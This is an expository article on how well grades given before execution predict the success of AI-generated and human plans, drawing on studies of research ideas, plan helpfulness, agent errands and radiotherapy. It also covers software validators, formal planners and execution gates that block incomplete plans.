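A grade given before anyone carries out a plan is a forecast of how well the plan will work. To check this forecast, researchers have to carry out plans with high and low grades and compare the results with the grades. Few have done so, because most plans take far longer to carry out than to read. The studies that come closest deal with research projects, quiz questions, everyday errands and radiotherapy.

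### Forty-three research ideas put to the test

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas that other experts had already graded. Each idea was a proposal for a better way to prompt language models, with a step-by-step experiment plan. People had written 19 of the proposals, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written 24. The graders did not know which were which.

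Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
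|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, the "effectiveness" score was a forecast of how well the method would work, and afterwards it was a rating of how well the method had worked in the experiments. On average, the graders' forecasts were almost exactly right for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

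The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it is not significant if each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the lead is significant on everything but novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but it does not show that the human ideas were better.

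The grades were also poor predictors of how individual ideas turned out. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas graders found more exciting on paper tended to score lower on excitement once carried out. These estimates are rough. With only 24 AI ideas, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54.

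Disagreement between graders also weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Random error may therefore explain part of the weak correlation between the scores of individual ideas. It can't explain why the AI ideas' average score fell so far, because random errors mostly cancel out over 24 ideas.

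### Why the graders missed the weaknesses

Many graders assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The grader was judging how valuable success would be without estimating how likely it was. Once the results were in, almost every reviewer considered them, and a method that barely beat a simple alternative scored badly even if it had sounded exciting.

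Graders of the proposals also paid little attention to the details of the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects complained that one used different measures from earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing. Careless execution probably doesn't explain the difference between the AI and human projects, though it could have caused some of these faults. Reviewers rated the two groups about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.4 out of 10 for AI and 6.5 for human) and gave their code the same average score.

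Some steps in the AI proposals were impossible. One called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that does not exist. Another relied on two datasets that lacked the social information about language use that the experiment needed. A grader who doesn't look up the datasets has no reason to notice these unmet preconditions.

Other steps were possible but too expensive. The researchers replaced human evaluations with automatic scoring in six of the AI proposals and none of the human ones. One of the six had earned high marks for excitement partly because it promised native speakers as judges, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. These replacements explain little of the overall drop, though. The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the full set and by 1.92 points without the six ideas.

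The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes to each, such as choosing a missing setting or writing out a prompt that the proposal only described. Si and colleagues allowed this as long as the core method stayed the same. They dropped one idea because it was so vague that the participant had to invent the method. The final scores therefore reflect plans that skilled people had repaired. A software agent that followed the original text literally would probably have done worse.

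The study covers one narrow kind of research and an AI model that is now old. Newer models may propose fewer impossible steps, but graders still won't know how an experiment will turn out.

### What it costs to find out

Si and colleagues paid $50 for each review, which took 52.5 minutes on average, so the 181 reviews cost about $9,000. They paid the researchers who carried out the ideas $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,660 per idea. For all 43 ideas, that comes to about $114,000 before computing costs.

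Execution thus cost nearly 13 times as much as review. It took about 28 times as many hours (4,400 against 158), but the cost ratio was smaller because the reviewers earned more per hour. Both ratios would probably be larger for grades given before execution, since these reviewers also had to read a finished paper and its code.

Whether a cheap grade is good value depends on how well it predicts. Suppose a laboratory grades a large number of ideas and carries out only the best-graded tenth. If grades and results both follow a bell curve, the chosen ideas will beat the average idea by:

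gain = 1.75 × correlation between grade and result

If grades and results have a correlation of 0.6, choosing plans by grade improves the average result by about one standard deviation, which would justify a lot of grading. With a correlation of 0.17, the gain is 0.3 standard deviations, and with zero, choosing by grade is no better than choosing at random.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

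Executing a plan is much cheaper if it takes only a few minutes. For *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,388 executions for about $4,000, or less than a dollar each, although some participants received course credit instead. They used an interface called Planorama to give 126 people AI-generated plans for answering 300 maths and trivia questions, with two plans per question.

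Participants first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. The researchers collected 5,584 of these comparisons. The interface then gave each participant one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice, and showed its steps one at a time. Participants had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator for maths questions and a search tool for trivia.

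A strong participant can succeed with a poor plan, so a simple average could credit the plan with that person's skill. The researchers allowed for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that a participant answers correctly is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the participant's skill, *β* is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and *γ* is how strongly success depends on skill. If *γ* and *θ* are both 1, the participant has a 73% chance of answering correctly with a plan whose *β* is 0, and a 50% chance with one whose *β* is 1. The full model also used the time taken for correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower *β* counted as more helpful.

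The table shows how often each method of choosing between two plans picked the more helpful one. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Method of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six models trained to predict human preferences | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| Which plan worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

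With 300 pairs of plans in total, neither figure for the participants is reliably better than chance. Even testing both plans with an AI agent only weakly predicted which would help a person. A plan's success evidently depends on who carries it out, so a test result from one executor may not hold for another.

The table may understate the accuracy of these forecasts. Each plan had only about seven executions, so chance must often have decided which of two similar plans came out ahead. That would pull every figure towards 50%, even if people were fairly good judges. But the researchers also made a comparison that does not depend on labelling one plan as better, and found that participants who happened to receive the plan they had chosen were generally no faster or more accurate than those who received the other one.

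In 129 cases, most participants preferred the less helpful plan. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Participants preferred a plan that looked for the country in a single search, but when one participant used it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Someone reading the plans could hardly have predicted what the search tool would return.

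Appealing wording misled people too. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, participants preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". The search tool sent five people to the page on *John Carter*, a flop. Everyone with the other plan answered correctly, compared with two thirds of those with the preferred plan.

Participants favoured short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Short plans helped somewhat with trivia, but no feature the researchers measured predicted which maths plans would help.

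Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans, and found that most failures came from people or the AI agent carrying out a valid step badly. A grader who checks only whether each step is correct will not notice that a correct plan is easy to carry out badly.

### Errands with a plausible plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied what happens when an AI agent carries out a plan under a person's supervision. They gave 248 people six tasks in a simulated environment. A small pilot group had rated three as relatively risky (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and three as less risky (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, wrote and ran the plans.

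Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 by checking whether it covered the request and gave the details that the correct actions required. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could do neither. The trust figures for the first three errands are calculated from the published ones.

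| Errand | Researchers' grade | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones. Across all groups, the correlation between their trust in a plan and its grade was only 0.06. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for, which the researchers think made them convincing. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

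The currency plan shows how a plan can look complete and still be carried out only in part. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the other. A reader would probably assume that both exchanges would happen. The tutorial explained this limit, but even when participants could split the step, only 10% to 13% of attempts succeeded.

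Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It improved the currency plan but lowered the quality of the repair plan and all three plans that had been perfect. For the alarms, success fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan but not correct the agent. Correcting the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, raising success from 6% to 23%. The plan for that trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

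Overall success ranged from 47% to 56% across the four groups, with no significant difference between them. Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the agent, and both increased their workload and lowered their confidence. These results are a reason for caution about relying on human approval to stop bad plans.

The researchers' grades predicted success much better than the participants' trust did. Attempts with a plan graded 1 or 2 succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for grades of 3 or 4 and 67% for a grade of 5. The correlation between grade and success was 0.40. But the researchers had a list of the correct actions and knew how the agent worked. A grade of 2 meant that the plan broke the format rules, so the failure of such plans is unsurprising. The study also used only six errands, and most of the lowest-graded plans were for one of them, the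 currency exchange.

Even when a plan received the top grade of 5, 235 of 717 attempts failed. Nearly all of these failed because the agent entered a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes, and if so, plan quality would account for more of the result.

### Choosing a plan for a real patient

Grades can also change when the grader knows that someone will act on them. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The AI system was a random forest, an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. According to *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), it planned radiotherapy for a new prostate cancer patient by finding the most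 similar cases among 99 earlier ones.

For each patient, an oncologist compared an AI plan with a human-made one without knowing which was which. In the first phase, the 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice didn't affect their care. In the second, another 50 patients were waiting for treatment and received the chosen plan. The number of oncologists and the figures in the last row come from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which reports a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the study's oncologists.

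| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 7 | 9 |
| AI plans acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| AI plans chosen over human-made ones | 83% | 61% |
| AI plans chosen when they were superior | 92% | 71% |

The fall from 83% to 61% is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare). The six-point fall in acceptability could easily be due to chance in groups of 50. The oncologists still considered most AI plans acceptable, but chose them less often when a patient would receive the treatment.

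The AI plans did not seem to get worse. Berlin said they were superior in about 80% of cases in both phases. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* quotes the study's conclusion that the main cause was a change in the doctors' perceptions and preferences. Tom Purdie, the senior author, told Borfitz that when two plans were of similar quality, doctors went back to the kind they had used before. Hiding the source can't prevent this, because a doctor can prefer a familiar-looking plan without knowing who made it.

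A change of graders may also have contributed. At least two of the nine oncologists in the second phase had not taken part in the first, and oncologists can differ widely in which plans they prefer. The two phases also involved different patients.

The figures cover doctors' choices, not how patients fared, so they can't show whether the choices made for real patients were right. Berlin described the second-phase choices as partly misjudgement, since doctors passed over superior plans. Alternatively, real responsibility may have made doctors notice things that the study's criteria left out. Either way, the simulation was a poor guide to what doctors would do in practice.

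The drop may not have lasted. UroToday reports that doctors at the hospital later chose the AI plan about 80% of the time, across more than 100 further patients. The doctors may have grown more familiar with the system's plans, but this later figure comes from routine care, not a controlled comparison.

### The debate about adoption

Researchers still disagree about whether such drops are typical. In *Parallel/Opposed*, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) present a debate between two medical physicists about automated radiotherapy planning. Joseph Harms argues that several studies found physicians preferred AI plans less often after adoption than in earlier testing. He concludes that people should stay closely involved in planning.

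Carlos Cardenas replies with two studies of head and neck cancer. In one, doctors who did not know the plans' source chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients about to be treated. In the other, reviewers judged 88% of automated plans usable without changes, compared with 78% of the plans that patients had received. The first study shows that doctors can accept automated plans at a high rate in real treatment. The second reviewed plans for past patients, so it doesn't address Harms's point about what happens after adoption.

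Experience at a Dutch hospital suggests another reason for caution. Kneepkens and colleagues found that all four oncologists accepted 95% of the breast cancer plans made by the AI model the hospital intended to introduce. Harms cites a later study, by some of the same researchers, of plans made after a model had entered use. Of 50 AI plans, 37 (74%) met every dose goal without changes, and small adjustments raised the share to 86%. Staff also adjusted 35% of the plans that already met every goal.

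The 95% and the 74% measure different things, since an oncologist can accept a plan that narrowly misses a goal. The difference between them therefore doesn't prove that the model performed worse in practice. But a hospital that expected to use 95% of the plans unchanged would have underestimated the remaining work.

### Where grades should predict well

None of these studies tested how a task's length or familiarity affects the accuracy of grades, so any rule about when to rely on a grade is an inference. The results do suggest some reasonable rules.

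Grades should predict results better for short plans, which have fewer chances to go wrong in ways the grader could not foresee. If an agent carries out each step correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake is enough to ruin the result, a sound plan succeeds 89% of the time if it has six steps but only 30% of the time if it has 60. In the errands study, perfect plans for alarms and flights nearly always worked, while the more complicated trip to Japan nearly always failed.

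Grades should also predict results better for familiar tasks, provided that graders have seen how similar plans turned out. Someone who has set hundreds of alarms has often learned the next morning whether the instructions were right. A researcher judging a new method has no such experience, and an oncologist may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked.

The grader also needs a full description of the task and of whoever will carry out the plan. The researchers who graded the errand plans knew that their agent could perform only one action per step, so they could see that the currency plan would fail. Graders of the research proposals lacked comparable information about whether a dataset existed or how much the experiments would cost. Looking up such facts before grading may help more than adding another grader.

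Even under good conditions, graders are probably better at separating workable plans from unworkable ones than at ranking two workable plans. The Planorama questions were short and clear, yet participants could barely predict which of two plans would help them more. The oncologists' judgements of acceptability also held up better in real treatment than their preferences did.

Whether grades predict results is hard to check in high-risk settings because people carry out only the plans that pass. Suppose a hospital's graders reject 20 of 100 treatment plans. Fifteen of the rejected plans would have failed, and eight of the 80 accepted plans do fail. The graders have cut the failure rate from 23% to 10%, but the hospital sees only the eight failures and can't tell how many the graders prevented. Si and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning plans at random, regardless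 of their grades. A hospital cannot give patients treatments that its experts have rejected, so it can compare grades with results only among the plans it accepted.

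## How software finds missing steps before a plan runs

Software can find some missing steps without running the plan or having anyone read it. These checks use few resources per plan and avoid the problem of human graders mentally filling in missing steps. The simplest check uses only how the text ended, while the most thorough one needs a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal.

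### Whether the text ended properly

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers limit how many tokens a response may contain. If a model reaches the limit, the text stops there, even if it is unfinished. The model's interface reports this separately from the text. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response from Claude includes a field named stop_reason. One value means that Claude finished naturally and another that it declined to respond. The value "max_tokens" means that the response hit the limit, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*. The equivalent field in OpenAI's *chat streaming* reference is finish_reason, which is "stop" for a natural ending and "length" for a response cut off for length.

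A program should read this field before it reads the plan, because the text may show no sign of a break. For example, if the limit cuts off the milk plan just after the third step, "Grab the milk", the plan looks short but finished because that step is a whole sentence and the numbering is in order. Asking for the plan in a format whose lists must end with a closing bracket makes such breaks easier to detect, but a program that reads line by line or adds missing brackets automatically will still accept the cut-off plan.

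The signal can also be missing. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reported that GPT-5's responses never included a reason for stopping at the limit, although GPT-5 mini's did. Another post, *Responses API* (2026), describes incomplete responses with no visible answer because the model had used up its tokens on hidden reasoning. These are users' reports, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. A cautious program would treat a missing reason as a possible truncation.

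A natural ending shows only that the model stopped by itself. It may still have forgotten the last step.

### Whether each action has the details it needs

Each tool that a software agent uses has a schema, which lists the tool's inputs and marks the required ones. A program can compare every action in a plan with its schema and reject any that lacks a required input. In the milk plan, "carry" needs an object and a destination, so "carry the glass" would fail.

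*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such schemas. In the main example, a user asks for next Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The forecasting tool needs a date and the city's coordinates, and the system rejects any call without them. The language model must point to a source for each value, such as a phrase in the user's message or a field in another tool's response, and a program then copies or converts the value. The model may not write the values itself, so it can't fill a gap with a made-up latitude. When the researchers removed this rule, scores on four benchmarks fell by 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points, though one of the four drops could be due to chance.

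A value with a genuine source can still be wrong. For example, the coordinates of Paris would satisfy the schema even if the user requested a forecast for Nice. The system uses a language model to compare each result with the request, but only after the call has run, when it may be too late to undo harm.

A program can also check that each action exists. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents that carry out tasks on live websites. When OpenAI's GPT-5 nano wrote out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, mostly because it invented things to click on. When it chose from a list of valid actions, only 2% were invalid. However, when the model was unsure, it tended to choose arbitrarily from the list, so some errors that a program could detect were replaced by errors that looked valid.

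### Whether the plan covers the whole request

A coverage check lists the results the user asked for and looks for an action that delivers each one. The weather request is for three forecasts, so a plan that produces only two is incomplete.

In Shrestha and colleagues' system, a language model makes this list and cites the words in the request that support each item. It separately lists anything that none of the tools can do, so that those parts of the request aren't lost. Each item becomes a goal that only its own action can meet, so one forecast can't count twice. If the list exceeds 64 items, the system rejects it instead of cutting off the end.

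The researchers also tested a version in which a language model writes the plan and a program rejects it unless each unfinished item has exactly one final action. The same rule would have rejected the errands study's currency plan, which put two exchanges into a single step.

A plan can include all three forecasts but no step to look up the cities' coordinates. Checking coverage alone won't reveal that gap, so a program has to work through the plan in order.

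### How a validator works through a plan

A validator represents the state of the world as a set of facts. For each action, someone has to specify its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The validator then follows these steps:

1. Start with the facts that are true at the beginning.
2. Check that all the next action's preconditions are among the current facts. If one is not, reject the plan.
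3. Remove the facts that the action makes false and add those it makes true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining actions.
5. After the last action, check that every fact in the goal is true.

In symbols, if *sᵢ* is the set of facts before action *aᵢ*, the next state is:

*sᵢ*₊₁ = (*sᵢ* \ del(*aᵢ*)) ∪ add(*aᵢ*)

Here del(*aᵢ*) contains the facts that *aᵢ* removes, and add(*aᵢ*) contains the facts it adds. A plan is valid if *sᵢ* contains all the preconditions of *aᵢ* at every step and the final state contains the whole goal.

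In the milk example, the fridge starts closed with the milk inside, and a glass is on the counter. The goal consists of two facts, "milk in glass" and "person has glass". The table gives one possible set of rules, for a robot with two hands that can reach the counter from the fridge.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fridge | None | Robot at fridge | None |
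| Open the fridge | Robot at fridge, fridge closed | Fridge open | Fridge closed |
| Grab the milk | Robot at fridge, fridge open, milk in fridge | Robot holding milk | Milk in fridge |
| Close the fridge | Robot at fridge, fridge open | Fridge closed | Fridge open |
| Pour the milk | Robot holding milk, glass on counter | Milk in glass | None |
| Carry the glass to the person | Glass on counter | Person has glass | Glass on counter, robot at fridge |

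The full plan passes. The next table shows what happens when a step is missing.

| Change to the plan | Precondition checks | Goal test |
|---|---|---|
| No "open the fridge" | Fail at "grab", because the fridge is not open | Not reached |
| Ends at "grab the milk" | Pass | Fails, because the person has no glass and the glass has no milk |
| No "pour the milk" | Pass | Fails, because the person receives an empty glass |
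| No "close the fridge" | Pass | Passes, unless the goal includes "fridge closed" |

A validator without a goal test would accept three of these four faulty plans.

Fixing the first error that a validator finds may not be enough, because a check that stops there leaves later steps unchecked. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) ran plans written by language models through VAL, a validator from 2004 that researchers still use, and simulated each plan up to its first unmet precondition. On average, 3.55 actions per plan could be executed, whereas the best possible plans averaged 9.47 actions. Among the invalid plans, 58.3% failed at the first action.

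Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator checks each action once, but a planner may have to search through a huge number of possible states. The milk example has only eight facts, which allow up to 2⁸ = 256 states, and each extra fact doubles that number.

### Letting a formal planner write the plan

In Shrestha and colleagues' system, a conventional planning program, not a language model, writes the plan. The system treats each tool as an action, with the tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. The planner searches for the shortest valid sequence of actions, while a language model interprets the request and chooses where each tool's inputs come from.

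To find out how much the planner contributed, the researchers replaced it with a language model. A validator checked the model's plan, including whether unfinished items matched final actions, and gave the model one chance to repair it. If the plan was still invalid, the system abandoned the request. In another version, a program worked backwards from the requested results to the inputs they needed, but ignored that one action can undo another. The table shows scores out of 100 with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The middle two columns are calculated from the published differences.

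| Benchmark | Ordinary agent, no formal plan | Language model's plan, validated | Working backwards | Formal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device settings and messages (ToolSandbox) | 52.3 | 64.4 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| Travel requests (ComplexFuncBench) | 47.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Conversations with several tasks (BFCL) | 34.0 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Shop orders (τ²-bench retail) | 47.4 | 53.5 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

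The version with validated plans beat the ordinary agent by 6 to 12 points, but not all of this gain came from the validator, because that version also checked sources and results. The researchers did not test the system without the one-to-one match, so the match's contribution is unknown.

The formal planner added another 4.4 to 16.8 points, partly because 23% of requests still ended with an invalid plan after the repair. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, only 4% did, and the planner's advantage shrank to between −0.1 and 4.8 points. Plans that passed the validator could still be flawed. On tasks where gpt-oss-20b never produced an invalid plan, the formal planner still led by 9.8 points, and some of the valid plans changed device settings unnecessarily or in the wrong order.

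A formally valid plan can still lack steps. The planner's solution to the weather request has five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The request takes seven, because Nice and Tuesday each need their own lookup. The plan passes because the formal model records only that some latitude is available, not which city it belongs to. Shrestha and colleagues designed it this way because nobody knows what the tools will return until they run. The language model has to add the two missing lookups along the way, and the validator can confirm only that they don't break the rest of the plan.

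### How often plans fail a validator

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models break the rules of a task. They wrote ordinary English descriptions of 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds. VAL checked the models' plans against a formal model of each task, which the language models couldn't see. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

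The four language models, including GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers chose models without built-in long reasoning because the prompting strategies they were testing were designed for such models. The best combination, GPT-4o with an instruction to think step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks.

Depending on the strategy, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action with an unmet precondition. Another 2.5% to 9% could run to the end but missed the goal. Only 1.3% were malformed, for example because they named an object that didn't exist, so a check of names and format would have caught very few of the bad plans. An unmet precondition can mean that a step is missing, but it can also mean that the right steps are in the wrong order or applied to the wrong object. The researchers did not separate these cases.

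Prompting strategies that used more tokens did not reliably solve more tasks. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several continuations of a plan, scores them and keeps the best, used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple request for a plan. (The paper's conclusion gives a range of up to 20 to 30 times for the most token-intensive strategies.) Averaged over the four models, Tree of Thoughts solved 27.5% of the solvable tasks, compared with 35% for the simple request. Asking the model to think step by step used three times as many tokens as the simple request and solved 47.5%. With so few tasks, though, none of the differences between strategies was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

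A second language model was also a poor substitute for a validator. In another part of the study, the models acted one step at a time, and an attempt ended if the model chose an action with an unmet precondition. This ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks, and 66% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action first. A validator with the task's formal model would have caught all these errors.

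The models identified a task as impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). A validator would reject every plan for such a task, but it couldn't determine whether a valid plan existed. A planner can prove that none exists by searching every reachable state. Shrestha and colleagues' planner stops after examining 2,048 states, so it can't prove a task impossible if there are reachable states it hasn't searched.

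### Missing steps in web agents' plans

A validator needs rules for what each action does, and nobody has written such rules for most websites. Aghzal and colleagues instead compared AI-generated plans for 104 web tasks with human plans drawn from experts' notes on the essential stages of each task. GPT-5 nano wrote one set of plans in ordinary English and another in PDDL, the formal planning language. The table shows what happened to the steps of the human plans.

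| Step in the human plan | English plans | PDDL plans |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by one step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Split into several smaller steps | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Only partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The AI-generated plans were more often too detailed than incomplete. The human plans averaged about three steps each, 316 in total, so the English plans were missing about 13 steps and the PDDL plans about seven. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, if the 13 missing steps all came from different plans, one in eight English plans was incomplete.

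Partly covered steps can matter as much as missing ones. One task required a search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, but both AI-generated plans only limited the search to years before 2015. A check for required fields would accept this step because the year field is not empty.

When the agent revised its plans after exploring the website, the share of missing steps stayed at about 4% for plans written in English but rose to 14.5% for plans written in PDDL. Yet the revised plans worked better. Some may have left out steps the agent had already completed, which would not be real omissions, but the researchers did not test this.

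The true rates of missing steps may be higher, because a language model matched the steps and LLM judges often give credit for missing items. But missing steps were not the agents' main problem. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed every step in only 38.5% of the tasks.

### What formal checks miss

A validator can test only the goals it receives, and translating a request into goals can drop a requirement. If the language model in Shrestha and colleagues' system left the Tuesday forecast out of the goals, a plan with two forecasts would pass every check before it ran. The system confirms that the words cited for each goal come from the user's message, but it relies on the language model to capture what the user meant. The researchers have not measured how often the model gets this wrong. A person could check the goals more quickly than the whole plan, since the weather request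 has three goals and takes seven calls.

A validator can also miss gaps in a plan when its rules are incomplete. In ToolSandbox, sending a message requires mobile service, and the researchers had to write this rule by hand. Without it, a validator would accept a plan that never switches the service on. The rules also helped an ordinary agent that had no formal planner. On tasks that depended on device settings, its score rose from 62.8 to 79.6 when it received the rules as notes. The full system scored 98.4.

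The starting facts can also be wrong. If someone has finished the milk since the robot last looked in the fridge, a plan that needs milk will still pass the validator, but the robot won't be able to carry it out.

Strict checks also reject plans that would work. In Shrestha and colleagues' system, a tool that returns "lat" does not satisfy another tool's requirement for "latitude" unless someone has recorded that the two names mean the same thing. The system also won't count a useful value as meeting a precondition if the documentation for the tool that returns it doesn't mention it. With gpt-oss-20b, their planner found no plan for 11% of requests. The researchers do not report how many of these requests were impossible and how many failed because of a missing connection or the search limit.

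### Another meaning of "complete"

In planning theory, "complete" often describes a planner that finds a plan for every problem that has one. This is different from a plan having every step its goal requires.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) use "complete" in a closely related sense. They study programs that write a plan for any problem of a certain kind. In one example, a man walks from a shed to a gate, collects every spanner on the way and uses a different one to tighten each loose nut. This strategy works for any number of nuts if there are enough spanners. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from 2026, wrote such programs for standard planning problems, together with proofs that every plan the programs produce can be carried out and reaches its goal. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted the proofs for 12 of the 13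 kinds of problem.

Each proof covers only problems that meet the conditions the researchers specified, and it doesn't cover requirements missing from the goal. A complete planner that looks for the shortest plan would always leave the fridge open unless the goal required it to be closed, because closing it takes an extra step.

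## Rules that stop an incomplete plan from being executed

A system that can't guarantee complete plans can still use an execution gate to block incomplete ones. The case for such gates is older than language models, and one of the clearest examples comes from radiotherapy.

### A plan saved without its beam shape

In March 2005, a radiotherapy machine in New York treated a throat cancer patient three times using a plan that had lost part of its data. The machine's beam passes between dozens of thin metal leaves, which a computer moves during each session to shield healthy tissue. The saved plan had no instructions for moving the leaves.

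*Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies*, from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), reconstructs the accident. The original plan was sound. Staff tested it on the machine, and the first four sessions went as intended. A doctor then asked for a lower dose to certain organs, so a planner revised a copy of the plan. The software had to save three items in order: the new beam intensities, a reference image and the leaf movements. It was supposed to store them permanently only when it had all three.

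The software failed while saving the image and displayed the message "Do you want to save your changes before application aborts?" The planner pressed "Yes", the program froze, and the planner apparently forced it to close. The database reverted to what it treated as its last valid state, which had the new intensities and part of the image but no leaf movements. Seconds later, the planner opened the plan on another computer. The software calculated the dose from the saved intensities, so nothing stopped the planner from saving the plan again.

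The leaves block much of the beam, so a plan that uses them keeps the beam on for longer. Without the leaves, the patient received 39 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in three sessions, or 13 gray per session instead of the usual 2 or so.

The hospital's rules required a new test on the machine and a physicist's review after any such revision. Staff didn't prepare the test until after the third session, and it exposed the fault at once. It is unclear whether a physicist reviewed the plan. Either check should have stopped the treatment, because the beam outline on the screen had no leaf shape. But the machine would run a plan whether or not anyone had done the checks. A simpler safeguard would have been software that blocked any plan of this type without leaf movements.

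In response to accidents like this one, ICRP called for software with better warnings, self-tests and interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe condition. Experienced staff could check older treatments with simple arithmetic, but simple arithmetic is not enough when a computer moves 80 or more leaves.

The frequency of such errors is disputed. A newspaper investigation cited 621 errors in New York. Tim Williams, then chairman of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, called that number misleading because it was only 0.0046% of about 13.6 million treatments over eight years (Keen, 2010, *NY Times article details radiation therapy errors*). But he counted every session as a treatment. If patients averaged 25 sessions each, there was about one reported error for every 880 patients.

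### The gate in code

The pseudocode below combines six rules: refuse by default, check independently of the planner, approve the whole plan first, require a separate check before irreversible steps, check again after any edit, and keep monitoring.

```
function run_with_gate(plan, request):
    required = independent_requirements(request)
    for check in checks_for(required):
        if check(plan) is not PASS:       # UNKNOWN is not PASS
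            return refuse(plan, check)
    approved = fingerprint(plan)

    for step in plan:
        if fingerprint(plan) != approved:
            return stop_safely("plan has changed")
        if preconditions(step) are not TRUE:
            return stop_safely("step not possible")
        if irreversible(step) and final_check(step) is not PASS:
            return stop_safely("no final approval")
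        execute(step, monitor)            # may trigger stop_safely
    return confirm_goal(required)
```

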